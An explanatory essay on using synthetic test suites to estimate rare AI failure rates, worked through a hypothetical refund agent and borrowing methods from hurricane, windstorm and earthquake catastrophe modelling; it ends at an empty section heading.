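# Using synthetic test suites to estimate how often AI systems fail rarely

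## Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

A synthetic test suite is a set of artificially generated tasks for testing an AI system, each with some way to judge the outcome. Developers mostly use these suites to compare models or look for faults. It is harder to use them to estimate how often a system will fail in service when the failures are so rare that a test set of ordinary size would probably contain none. Such failures can still matter because of the volume of use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Modellers of storms and earthquakes have long worked with a similar shortage of observations, and their methods can guide these estimates.

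### A refund agent

Suppose a payments company uses an AI agent to decide 10 million refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and pays or declines. On about 1 request in 100,000, it pays a refund that the policy forbids. The case is invented, but its scale is realistic. In *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*, Maruccia reports that Visa handled 106 million payment disputes in 2025, close to 9 million a month, and is bringing AI tools into the work.

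At that rate the company wrongly pays about 100 refunds a month, or one every seven hours. Yet a tester who tries the agent on 1,000 typical requests before launch has a 99% chance of seeing no wrong payments, so the company can't tell from a clean result whether the agent will make 100 wrong payments a month or none.

### What a clean run establishes

Let p be the chance that the agent wrongly pays a request drawn at random from real traffic. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the upper bound is about 3/n.

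Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. Twenty operations without complications provide little evidence about a complication that affects one patient in 200.

The rule also gives the number of clean tests needed to support a claim. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean tests. The exact figure is 2,995, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates for software that reads financial documents. Claiming a rate below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000, and Kaur (2026) calculates the exact figure as 299,572 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The table applies the same formulas to the refund agent, assuming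 its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000.

| Tests run | Wrong payments expected | Chance of seeing none | 95% upper bound if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.02 | 97.9% | 1 in 701 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5.0% | 1 in 100,000 |

The two smallest sizes come from real test suites. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful prompts, has 520 items, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur audited has 2,100. If the system passed all 520 items in a test, the company still could not rule out 57,000 wrong payments a month.

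The company can expect to support the claim in the last row only if its agent fails much less often than claimed. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 will nearly always fail at least once in 300,000 tests. For an even chance of no failures, the true rate has to be about 1 in 430,000. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 474,000 tests in all, with no second failure, to reach the same bound.

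Estimating a failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured in n tests is about √(p/n). Dividing by p gives a relative standard error of 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with how many randomly chosen cases a test of an AI system needs, uses the √(p/n) approximation for its confidence interval. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 10 million tests, as many as the decisions the agent makes in a month. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% would need about 38 million.

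All of these figures depend on the tests being independent, which they often aren't. If the testers write one template and fill it with 25 different names and amounts, the 25 requests will tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. For m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, Kaur gets a divisor of 3.4, which would reduce 300,000 refund tests to the equivalent of about 88,000 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but such clustering always makes a run with no failures more likely and so less informative.

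Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight-control and similar systems whose probability of failure must not exceed one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but that testers can run quickly.

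The refund agent is a much easier case. It fails every seven hours, and at ten seconds a decision, 100 copies would finish 300,000 tests in under nine hours. But the company doesn't have 300,000 realistic requests for which it knows the right decision. Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Old requests from the company's files help, but many have no verified decision, and the files may contain few of the kinds of requests that a new agent gets wrong. These gaps make generating tasks appealing.

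### Which request arrives, and what the agent does with it

A task is one input or situation that the system must handle, here a refund request with the order history and policy that the agent can consult. The target distribution is the mix of tasks that the system will meet in real use, with each kind at its real frequency. A generator produces synthetic tasks and may be a template, a statistical model, a language model or a simulator. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure.

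*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in nearly the same way. An input is drawn from a fixed deployment distribution, the output may vary by chance, and a function returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is defined partly by that function, so a stricter grader who also counts borderline refunds as wrong will find a higher rate in the same agent.

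Chance enters this set-up twice. One source is which request arrives. The other is what the agent does with it, since a language model usually samples its output and may decide the same request differently on a second run. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one fixed query produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability. Writing it as p(x) for a task x, the overall failure rate is the average over the target distribution P:

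p = E[p(x)], with x drawn from P.

Agents that fail in very different ways can have the same value of p. Suppose agent A always pays wrongly on one request in 100,000 and never on the rest. Agent B is vulnerable to one request in 1,000 and pays those wrongly one time in 100. Agent C has a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying wrongly on every request. All three make about 100 wrong payments a month, and running each fresh task once cannot distinguish them. But if the company runs the agent twice on every request and pays only if both runs approve, C's rate drops to 1 in 10 billion and B's to 1 in 10 million, while A's stays at 1 in 100,000.

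The split also affects how to allocate test runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to separate the variance of a test score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to varying answers to the same question. Miller made the same split in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Repeated runs on the same tasks shrink only the second part. Agent A has no second part, so 300,000 runs spread over 30,000 requests are no more informative than 30,000 tests. For agent B, the same plan raises the variance by only about 9% compared with 300,000 fresh requests. Wang finds that varying answers are typically the larger source of noise when two models answer the same questions. But those comparisons are at ordinary accuracies, so a rare failure could still be concentrated like A's rather than spread out like B's. Where fresh tasks are easy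 to obtain, one run on each is always at least as good for estimating p.

### Finding failures and counting them

Testers can build a suite to find failures or to count them, and a suite that does one well may be useless for the other. In software engineering, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished the two in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. "Debug testing" probes a program for defects so that programmers can remove them, while "operational testing" runs it on inputs with the same statistical distribution as real use and observes any failures.

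Suppose the refund company hires a team to attack its agent. The team writes 10,000 requests with doctored receipts, hidden instructions and orders split across several accounts, and the agent wrongly pays 300 of them. The company learns a great deal about what to repair, but it can't conclude that the agent fails 3% of the time, because that percentage depends on which attacks the team chose to write. A less inventive team would have reported a lower one. Frankl and colleagues state plainly that debug testing yields no technically defensible estimate of reliability. They also show that debug testing can do little to improve a program's reliability when it finds many failures that hardly ever occur in operation, since repairing them makes little difference. They construct cases in which debug testing leaves the more reliable program and others in which operational testing does.

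Safety benchmarks for language models mostly serve to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent everyday use, but they may still closely resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

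A test suite meant to estimate how often a system fails has to start from real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) forecasts misbehaviour rates using about 1.3 million production conversations. The attack team's 10,000 requests could also help estimate a failure rate, but only if someone knew how often each kind of request occurs in real traffic and weighted the results accordingly, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

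### Sampling error and generator error

Even a suite built to count can miss the true rate in two ways. Sampling error comes from running too few tests. It is the error in all the arithmetic above, and it shrinks as the number of tests grows. Generator error comes from a difference between the tasks that the generator produces and the target distribution. If Q is the generator's own mix of tasks and p_Q the agent's failure rate on it, then

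estimate − p = (estimate − p_Q) + (p_Q − p).

More tests drive the first bracket towards zero and leave the second exactly where it was.

In the refund case, suppose that one real request in 20,000 comes with an altered receipt, that the agent pays one in five of these, and that it makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the generator never produces a request with an altered receipt. The company runs 300,000 generated requests, sees no failures, and computes an upper bound of 1 in 100,000. It then runs 300 million, again sees none, and computes a bound of 1 in 100 million. Customers with altered receipts still collect about 100 wrong refunds a month. The second bound is correct for the generator's requests, but the failure rate on real traffic is a thousand times higher. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures places no upper bound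 on the failure rate in deployment without some assumption that links the test distribution to the deployment distribution.

Much of the statistical work on rare failures assumes that the evaluation and deployment distributions are the same. Jones and colleagues make this assumption to study the effect of scale alone. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but it doesn't address generator error. Replaying real requests narrows the gap between the two distributions but doesn't close it, because next month's customers will differ from last month's.

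Hazard modellers have long faced the same problem. A coast with 100 years of records has about an 82% chance of never having recorded a storm that occurs, on average, once in 500 years. So modellers describe mathematically how storms form and move, then simulate thousands of years of them to build an event catalogue, a large set of simulated storms with a frequency assigned to each. They use the catalogue to estimate return periods, the average time between storms at least as severe as a given level. They check it against the historical record for milder, more common storms, where there is enough data, and rely on it for the severe storms that the record lacks. A company could treat generated refund requests in the same way, checking the suite against failures that are common enough to count before trusting it on rare ones. It would run the same risk as the modellers, whose catalogue can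 match a century of ordinary storms and still omit a kind of storm that didn't occur in that century.

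## How hazard modellers build a synthetic event catalogue

Reliable worldwide records of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) start only in about 1980. Around 90 cyclones form each year, about 16 reach land with winds above 33 m/s, and each of those usually affects less than 500 km of coast. Many coasts may therefore have no landfall in the record, as Bloemendaal, Haigh and colleagues (2020) note in *Generation of a global synthetic tropical cyclone hazard dataset using STORM*. Insurers still need figures for much rarer events, because European law requires them to hold enough capital to withstand a 1-in-200-year loss, according to Lockwood, Guentchev and colleagues (2022) in *Using high-resolution global climate models from the PRIMAVERA project*.

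To estimate rare losses from a short record, modellers usually start by cleaning the record. They then fit models of how often events occur, where they occur and how strong they become. With these models, they simulate thousands of years of events, convert each event into local intensity and loss, and derive an exceedance curve, which gives the chance per year of exceeding each level of loss.

### Resampling past storms

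STORM, a generator built by Bloemendaal and colleagues, produces synthetic cyclones by statistically recombining the behaviour of past ones. They started with the storms of 1980 to 2018. Warning centres average wind speed over different periods, so the team converted every figure to a ten-minute average, multiplying the one-minute and three-minute readings by 0.88. They kept only the parts of each storm's track where the wind exceeded 18 m/s and interpolated its position to three-hour steps. They also dropped the South Atlantic, where too few cyclones had formed for a statistical fit, so the synthetic catalogue cannot include cyclones there. About 2,600 storms remained.

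For frequency, STORM uses a Poisson model. If events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of exactly k events in one year is

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The variance of this count equals its mean, so modellers need only the mean, λ, for each ocean basin. The observed averages are 22.5 cyclones a year in the western Pacific, 10.8 in the North Atlantic and 2.0 in the northern Indian Ocean. With λ = 2.0, about 13.5% of simulated years have no cyclone in the northern Indian Ocean.

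STORM then gives each cyclone a month and a starting point, favouring those where more past cyclones formed, and moves it in three-hour steps. The change in longitude at each step depends on the change before it:

Δx(t) = a₀ + a₁Δx(t−1) + random noise

Bloemendaal and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each 5° band of latitude. The rule for latitude has one extra term. Central pressure follows a similar rule, and STORM calculates the wind from the pressure.

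Without a limit, these random steps could deepen a storm beyond what is physically possible. STORM therefore uses maximum potential intensity, a theoretical limit on how strong a cyclone can become over water of a given temperature under given atmospheric conditions. Simulated storms tend to weaken as they approach it. However, STORM's values for this limit also come mostly from the 38-year storm record. Bloemendaal and colleagues grouped past storms by sea temperature, took the largest pressure drop in each group and fitted a curve through these maxima. They used independent theoretical calculations only to set an outer bound.

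Where one basin had too few measurements, the team used data from the others. They pooled worldwide data on the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds. This gave North Atlantic storms an average radius of about 50 km, compared with about 70 km in the record.

The team used STORM to simulate 10,000 years in blocks of 1,000, with about 72 storms a year, or roughly 720,000 in total. The main gain from resampling is that a cyclone that narrowly missed an island in 1995 can now help estimate the island's risk, because similar simulated storms hit it. The catalogue repeats the average climate of 1980 to 2018 with different random draws, so it isn't a reconstruction of the last 10,000 years. Bloemendaal and colleagues warn that it doesn't capture climate swings over several decades.

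### Calculating intensity from physics

Earlier methods often fitted a standard probability distribution to the strengths of storms that had passed near a city. In *A Statistical Deterministic Approach to Hurricane Risk Assessment*, Emanuel, Ravela and colleagues (2006) objected that this makes the estimated frequency of intense storms depend on the shape of the distribution's tail, where there is very little data. They generated storm tracks statistically but used a physical model of a cyclone coupled to the ocean to calculate the intensity along each track. Their record held 29 storms for Miami and 27 for Boston, and they simulated 3,000 for Miami.

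One method of making the tracks, like STORM's, drew each step from the movements of past storms. The other generated artificial winds with realistic averages and variability, then used them to move the storms. Both methods gave similar wind statistics for Miami, but their most intense storms took different paths. Several of the 30 most intense storms from the first method approached Miami from west of south, while none from the second did. A random sample of all the tracks showed no such difference.

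Emanuel and colleagues think the likely explanation is wind shear, the change of wind with height, which weakens cyclones. Winds that carry a storm towards Miami from that direction tend to come with strong shear. The second method kept this link because it took both track and shear from the same artificial winds, while the first drew them separately. A generator whose tracks and shear are each realistic can therefore still produce the wrong extreme storms if it combines them incorrectly.

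Both methods still took their starting points from past storms. Emanuel, Sundararajan and Williams removed that dependence in *Hurricanes and Global Warming* (2008). They scattered weak vortices with winds of 12 m/s at random over the oceans and seasons, and counted as cyclones only those that strengthened to 21 m/s. Most of these "seeds" dissipate, and over 99% did so quickly in *LASSE* (2025), which used the method to study storm tides in Bangladesh.

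The surviving seeds included a few in the South Atlantic, about one every seven years. A physical generator can therefore supply events from a region with too little data for a statistical one. Modellers still need the historical record to set the overall frequency, because there is very little theory about how many cyclones should form. Emanuel, Sundararajan and Williams scaled the number of simulated storms to match the observed global rate. *Increasing countries financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling* (2022) turns more than 90,000 cyclones from this method into a 10,000-year series and notes the same need for calibration.

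An open version of the method makes it easier to see which parts are physics. Lin, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *An Open-Source, Physics-Based, Tropical Cyclone Downscaling Model with Intensity-Dependent Steering*. Two equations govern a storm's wind speed v and the moisture m of its core, where m = 1 means fully moist:

dv/dt = (C/2h)[aβV²m³ − (1 − γm³)v²]

dm/dt = (C/2h)[(1 − m)v − χSm]

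V is the potential intensity, S is the wind shear, and χ measures how dry the surrounding air is. The factor a falls below 1 when the storm stirs up colder water. C describes the exchange of heat with the sea, h is the depth of the lowest layer of air, and β and γ are constants. Over water that stays warm, a storm with a fully moist core settles at v = V. Shear and dry air lower the core's moisture, m, and keep the storm's intensity below V.

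The rest of the model relies more on observation. Simulated storms move with a weighted average of the winds at two heights, about 1.5 km and 10 km, plus a small drift the storm itself causes. Lin and colleagues fitted the weights to past storms and found that stronger storms follow the upper winds more. They also adjusted the number of seeds near the equator, basin by basin, until simulated cyclones formed at the right latitudes. They changed the formula for a seed's initial moisture because an earlier formula made simulated storms intensify much faster than real ones.

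The refund company has no equivalent of these equations. No established theory predicts which requests its agent will get wrong, so a generator of refund requests would have to rely far more on records of past requests and its designers' assumptions.

### Taking events from climate-model runs

A climate model calculates global weather from physical equations, and storms form in it without anyone specifying their rate or tracks. Modellers can run it for many simulated years and collect the storms that form.

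Lockwood and colleagues did this for European winter windstorms, using 21 runs of five models. A tracking program found the storms, and for each one the team recorded a footprint, the strongest gust at every grid point over 72 hours. This produced about 1,300 years of storms. The frequency of each kind of storm comes directly from the runs, while the team considers frequency difficult to estimate for footprints generated by purely statistical methods. However, all 21 runs used the same observed sea-surface temperatures from 1950 to 2014. The weather differs between runs, but the catalogue includes only those 65 years of ocean conditions, a much narrower range than 1,300 years would suggest.

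The last step uses the observed record again. Most of the models provided daily winds rather than gusts, and all had some bias, so Lockwood and colleagues used quantile mapping, which replaces a model wind with the observed gust of the same rank. For example, a wind at the model's 99th percentile becomes a gust at the 99th percentile of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They used 36 years of ERA5, so a simulated wind rarer than anything in those years has no observed gust of equal rank, and converting it requires a further assumption. They found that the strength of the most severe storms depended on the conversion and correction method, and they advise care with very long return periods.

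Machine learning may greatly reduce the computation needed for long runs. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator of a global storm-resolving model* (Kwa, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model trained to imitate a physical simulation with a 3 km grid. Running the emulator takes less than one three-hundredth as much computation. It was trained on nine years of output from that simulation, supplemented by 90 years from a related, coarser one. The emulator closely matches the 3 km simulation's rain and wind up to the 99.9999th percentile.

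The grid has 66 million cells, so about 66 cells in every snapshot of the globe exceed that one-in-a-million percentile. Agreement at this level doesn't test whether the emulator reproduces winds that hit a given town once in 200 years. A version of the emulator with a single denoising network, which turns random noise into detailed weather, couldn't produce the full strength of the winds in the most extreme events, so Kwa and colleagues trained two networks for different noise levels.

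### Earthquake catalogues

Large earthquakes can be centuries apart on the same fault, so modellers use small ones to estimate their frequency. The Gutenberg–Richter relation describes how the yearly number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M declines:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here *a* sets the overall level of activity, and *b* is usually close to 1, so each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A region with one earthquake a year of magnitude 5 or more would have one of magnitude 7 or more each century.

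The line can't continue indefinitely. An earthquake one magnitude larger releases about 32 times as much energy but is only ten times rarer, so with no upper limit the average energy release would be infinite. Modellers therefore use physical reasoning to limit the tail beyond the range of observations, as they do with potential intensity. They set a maximum magnitude from the size of the faults, the speed at which the ground on either side moves, and the largest known earthquakes.

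Earthquakes also trigger aftershocks, which violates the Poisson assumption of independence. Some modellers remove aftershocks from the record and treat the remaining main shocks as a Poisson process. Others simulate the triggering. In their simulations, larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, and the aftershock rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the triggering earthquake.

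### From events to an exceedance curve

Modellers next work out what each event would do at particular places. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, a guide from a developer of open loss-modelling software, describes the usual steps. For a windstorm, the model calculates the strongest gust at each grid point, allowing for terrain and surface roughness. A vulnerability curve then converts the gust into a mean damage ratio, the average share of a building's value that would be lost. Suppose a gust of 45 m/s has a mean damage ratio of 4%. A house worth $300,000 would suffer $12,000 of damage on average, and an insurer whose policy has a $2,000 deductible would pay about $10,000. Similar houses can suffer quite different damage in the same gust, so the model also needs a distribution around the average.

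Modellers repeat the calculation for every event and every policy to produce an event loss table. Each row i has a yearly rate rᵢ and a loss, or a distribution of possible losses. *Towards a More Dynamical Paradigm for Natural Catastrophe Risk Modeling* (Stephenson, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) explains how modellers use the table to simulate a year. They add up the rates to get a total r, draw the number of events from a Poisson distribution with mean r, and pick that many rows, choosing row i with probability rᵢ/r. Then they draw a loss for each row picked.

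An insurer can summarise these years with two exceedance curves. The occurrence curve gives the chance that the largest single loss in a year exceeds x, and the aggregate curve gives the chance that the year's total does. If each row has one fixed loss, the occurrence curve is

P(largest loss > x) = 1 − exp(−R(x)),

where R(x) is the sum of the rates of all rows with losses above x. To read either curve from a 10,000-year simulation, the modeller sorts the yearly figures from largest to smallest. The 50th largest marks the level that about 0.5% of years reach, so it estimates the 200-year loss. *Estimation of global tropical cyclone wind speed probabilities using the STORM dataset* similarly takes return periods for wind speed directly from STORM's simulated storms.

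Longer catalogues give smoother curves. Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, lists simulations of 10,000 to 500,000 years on its *Event set* page and describes their basis as a "scientific extrapolation of actual historical data". *Global coastal wind hazard maps from the CHAZ tropical cyclone model* states that large sets of synthetic storms allow estimates for events that have not occurred but could occur under the model.

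### The shape of the tail

Extreme-value theory offers a general formula for extrapolating beyond the record. Choose a high threshold u, such as a wind of 30 m/s. For a wide range of underlying distributions, the amounts by which winds exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A negative ξ implies a maximum possible wind of u − σ/ξ, while a positive ξ implies no maximum and more frequent extremes.

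If winds cross the threshold λ times a year, they exceed a level z at a yearly rate of λ(1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this rate to 1/T and solving for z gives the T-year return level:

z_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(λT) when ξ = 0.

Take a place where the wind exceeds 30 m/s on average once every two years, so λ = 0.5, and let σ = 5. The table shows the return levels in m/s for three shapes.

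| Return period | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 37.4 | 38.0 | 38.7 |
| 50 years | 43.8 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| 200 years | 48.5 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| 1,000 years | 53.1 | 61.1 | 73.1 |

The three curves differ by little more than 1 m/s at ten years and by almost 11 m/s at 200 years. A 40-year record would contain about 20 winds above the threshold. With n such winds, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.22 for n = 20 and ξ near 0. A 40-year record is therefore too short to distinguish between the three shapes. Separating ξ = 0 from ξ = 0.1 by two standard errors would take about 400 winds above the threshold, or 800 years of observations.

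If a modeller assumes ξ = 0 and simulates 10,000 years, the catalogue will contain about 50 winds above 53.0 m/s. The standard error of that count is √50, or about 7, so the sampling error is about 14%, which corresponds to only about 0.7 m/s in wind speed. With 500,000 years, the sampling error in the count would fall to 2%, and the catalogue would give a very precise estimate of 53.0 m/s for the 200-year wind.

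None of this shows that the shape is right. A wind of 53.0 m/s occurs about once in 88 years if the true shape is +0.1, but about once in 960 years if it is −0.1. A wrong shape is a generator error, so a longer catalogue can't reveal it.

A modeller who uses STORM or Emanuel's method never chooses ξ directly. The tail comes from the rules for pressure, moisture and energy, and potential intensity makes it bounded or nearly so. These rules are a better basis for extrapolation than a curve fitted to 20 wind speeds, but they make the assumption about the tail harder to see because it is spread over many equations and tuned coefficients.

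### Clustering and the tail of windstorm losses

A catalogue with the right distribution for single storms can still misrepresent a bad year, because the Poisson model treats storms as independent and European windstorms often come in groups. In the winter of 2013/14, four of them, Christian, Xavier, Dirk and Tini, together cost insurers more than $3 billion. Large-scale weather patterns such as the North Atlantic Oscillation, a shifting difference in air pressure over the ocean, make some winters much stormier than others.

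Clustering shows up as extra variance in the number of storms. A common measure is the overdispersion,

φ = Var(N)/E(N) − 1,

which is 0 for a Poisson count. STORM's own input has some. The yearly number of North Atlantic cyclones in the record has a standard deviation of 3.9, which gives φ ≈ 0.4, while STORM's simulated counts have the 3.3 that the Poisson model implies. With only 38 seasons, though, the observed figure is uncertain.

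Stephenson and colleagues made an artificial event loss table of 55,000 rows, similar to those for European windstorms, to see how much clustering matters for losses. They simulated 100,000 years with each of five models. The first model kept all event rates fixed, while the other four varied them from year to year with a random variable that represented the state of the atmosphere. All five models had the same average annual loss, and the four with varying rates had an overdispersion close to 0.3.

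In two of these four models, a stormy year multiplied the rate of every storm by the same factor, which makes clustering weaker among severe storms. If the factor has mean 1 and variance φ/r, a storm count with mean m has variance m + m²φ/r, so its overdispersion (variance divided by mean, minus 1) is mφ/r. For the most severe 1% of storms, m is r/100, and the overdispersion drops from 0.3 for all storms to 0.003. In the other two models, Stephenson and colleagues set the rates to keep the overdispersion near 0.3 at every level of severity, so a stormy year raised the rate of severe storms by a much larger factor than the rate of mild ones.

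The table gives the changes relative to fixed rates. Expected shortfall is the average loss in years worse than the 200-year loss.

| How the rates vary | Clustering among severe storms | 200-year annual loss | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of year | Fades | +1.4% | +3% |
| Continuous (lognormal) | Fades | +1.3% | +3% |
| Two kinds of year | Persists | +17.1% | +19% |
| Continuous (lognormal) | Persists | +32.9% | +50% |

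Adding clustering of the first kind hardly mattered. Clustering that persisted among the severe storms raised the tail, by an amount that depended heavily on how the rates varied. The average loss and the overall number of storms are nearly the same in all four models, so they would not help a modeller choose between them. The curves for annual loss separate only beyond a return period of about 20 years, and a record of a few decades contains only one or two such years.

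These percentages come from an artificial table and an assumed overdispersion, so they illustrate how sensitive the tail can be but don't estimate the error in any commercial model. There is some evidence for the more expensive kind of clustering, as Stephenson and colleagues cite findings that clustering increases among more intense windstorms, especially over northern Europe and Scandinavia. They also say modellers need more reliable ways to measure how clustering changes with intensity. The intense storms needed to settle this are the rarest in the record.

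## How a hazard catalogue is checked against the record

Modellers have several ways to compare the number, strength and location of a catalogue's milder events with the record. They need other kinds of evidence to check the most severe events.

### Cutting the simulation to the length of the record

The long-run average of even a perfect simulation won't exactly match the average of a short record, because a short record varies by chance. So the modeller draws many pieces from the simulation, each as long as the record, and calculates the same statistic for each. If the observed value lies outside the range that covers 95% of the pieces, the simulation probably has the wrong climate.

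Kelder, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Using UNSEEN trends to detect decadal changes in 100-year precipitation extremes*, applied this test to rainfall in western Norway. The UNSEEN method treats old seasonal forecasts as alternative histories. A European weather centre had run its seasonal model 25 times from the start of every month since 1981, with slightly different initial conditions each time. After the first month or so, the simulated weather no longer depends on the actual starting weather, so each run gives an autumn that could have happened. Four start months, 25 runs and 35 years gave 3,500 simulated autumns, and Kelder and colleagues took the wettest three days from each.

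Before comparing these with observations, they ran two checks on the simulation alone. The independence test checks whether runs repeat each other, which would inflate the sample without adding information. They calculated the rank correlation between every pair of runs, 300 pairs for each start month, and compared the results with those from shuffled data. The correlations for Norway were no larger than chance would produce. The stability test checks for drift, since a model may slowly move towards its own climate as a forecast runs on. They compared the rainfall distributions for the four start months and found them nearly identical. Neither test checks whether the amount of simulated rain is realistic, so a simulation with far too little rain could pass both.

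The fidelity test compares the simulation with observations. Kelder and colleagues drew 10,000 simulated series of 35 autumns and calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (the weight of the tails) of each. The observed mean and standard deviation lay above the simulated range. Observed extremes were on average 1.74 times the simulated ones, partly because the team had used only the model's large-scale rain and left out local showers, which its 36 km grid can't resolve. They multiplied every simulated value by 1.74 and repeated the test, and the simulation passed.

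The second result is weaker evidence than the first would have been, because multiplying by the ratio of the means forces the means to agree. The standard deviations could still have disagreed, and so could the skewness and kurtosis, which multiplication doesn't change. But 35 values give only rough estimates of skewness and kurtosis. When Kelder and colleagues fitted extreme-value distributions to 35-year series, they couldn't tell whether the tail was bounded, exponential or heavy.

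After the correction, floods like those of 2005 and 2014 had a return period of 21 years, with a 95% interval of 19 to 24. The return period estimated from the record alone was 60 years, with an interval from 18 years to infinity. The wettest simulated event was 1.5 times the largest observed one, with a return period of about 2,000 years. Kelder and colleagues caution that such intervals are purely statistical. The uncorrected simulation also gave narrow intervals, but around values that were much too low.

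### Testing earthquake forecasts on later earthquakes

A modeller who has already seen the record can adjust a catalogue until it passes. Seismologists avoid this by finalizing the forecast before the test period begins. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group, collects forecasts and compares them with the earthquakes that follow. A forecast in the standard format divides a region into cells by location and magnitude and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each cell, λᵢ.

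The count test, or N-test, adds up the forecast's expected counts across all cells and compares the total with the number of earthquakes observed. Suppose a forecast expects 20 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in five years and 31 occur. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 20, the chance of 31 or more is about 1.4%, so the forecast fails. But aftershocks make earthquake counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the variance is three times the mean, the chance rises to about 10% and the same forecast passes. Newer versions of the test therefore let modellers submit thousands of simulated catalogues, and testers check where the observed count falls among the simulated counts.

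The magnitude and location tests (M-test and S-test) use a likelihood score. If nᵢ earthquakes occur in cell i, the log-likelihood is

L = Σ (nᵢ ln λᵢ − λᵢ − ln nᵢ!).

The magnitude test combines all locations, and the location test combines all magnitudes. In both, the tester first rescales the forecast to the observed number of earthquakes, so that a wrong count doesn't cause a failure here too. The tester then simulates many sets of earthquakes from the forecast and calculates L for each. The forecast fails if the real earthquakes have a lower L than 95% of the simulated sets.

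If an earthquake occurs in a cell where the forecast rate is zero, L falls to minus infinity, and that single earthquake refutes the forecast. So these tests can reveal that a forecast left out a kind of event, but only after such an event has happened.

These tests also have little power at large magnitudes. With b = 1 in the Gutenberg–Richter relation, 31 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more should include about 0.31 of magnitude 7 or more. Under a rival forecast with twice as many large earthquakes, the expected number would be 0.62. The chance of seeing none is 73% under the first forecast and 54% under the second, so a five-year test will rarely distinguish them.

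### Calibrating winter storms station by station

Wind varies greatly over short distances, so a storm catalogue can match Europe's average gusts and still be wrong in most towns. Aon, an insurance broker that also builds catastrophe models, therefore compares its storms with records from individual weather stations. *Development of a New Stochastic Event Set for European Wind Storms* (Brocklehurst, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The team took about 62,500 winter storms, or roughly five a year, from over 12,000 years of climate simulations and refined them from a 27 km grid to a 3 km one. Because the storms come from a physical model, the team expects their climatology and clustering to be realistic.

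For each station, they then compared the distribution of simulated gusts with the observed one, which came from station records covering 30 to 60 years. They used the differences to derive correction coefficients and applied these to the storms.

This comparison can reveal a valley where the model's winds are too weak or a coast where they are too strong. It is harder to correct gusts rarer than any in the record. Suppose that at one station the observed gusts exceed the simulated ones by 10% at a return period of 2 years and by 4% at 20 years. If the simulated 200-year gust is 50 m/s, applying a constant 10% correction gives 55 m/s. Continuing the downward trend gives a correction of −2%, or 49 m/s. The station's record contains too few severe gusts to show which correction is better. Kelder and colleagues faced the same choice in Norway and used a single factor, because more flexible corrections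 depend heavily on the few largest observations.

Because one severe storm can hit hundreds of stations on the same day, a thousand stations with 40 years of data each provide far fewer than 40,000 independent years. Once a modeller has used a station to calibrate the catalogue, agreement at that station is no longer a test. The modeller has to hold back some stations or years for testing, which leaves less data for calibration.

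### Review by a regulator

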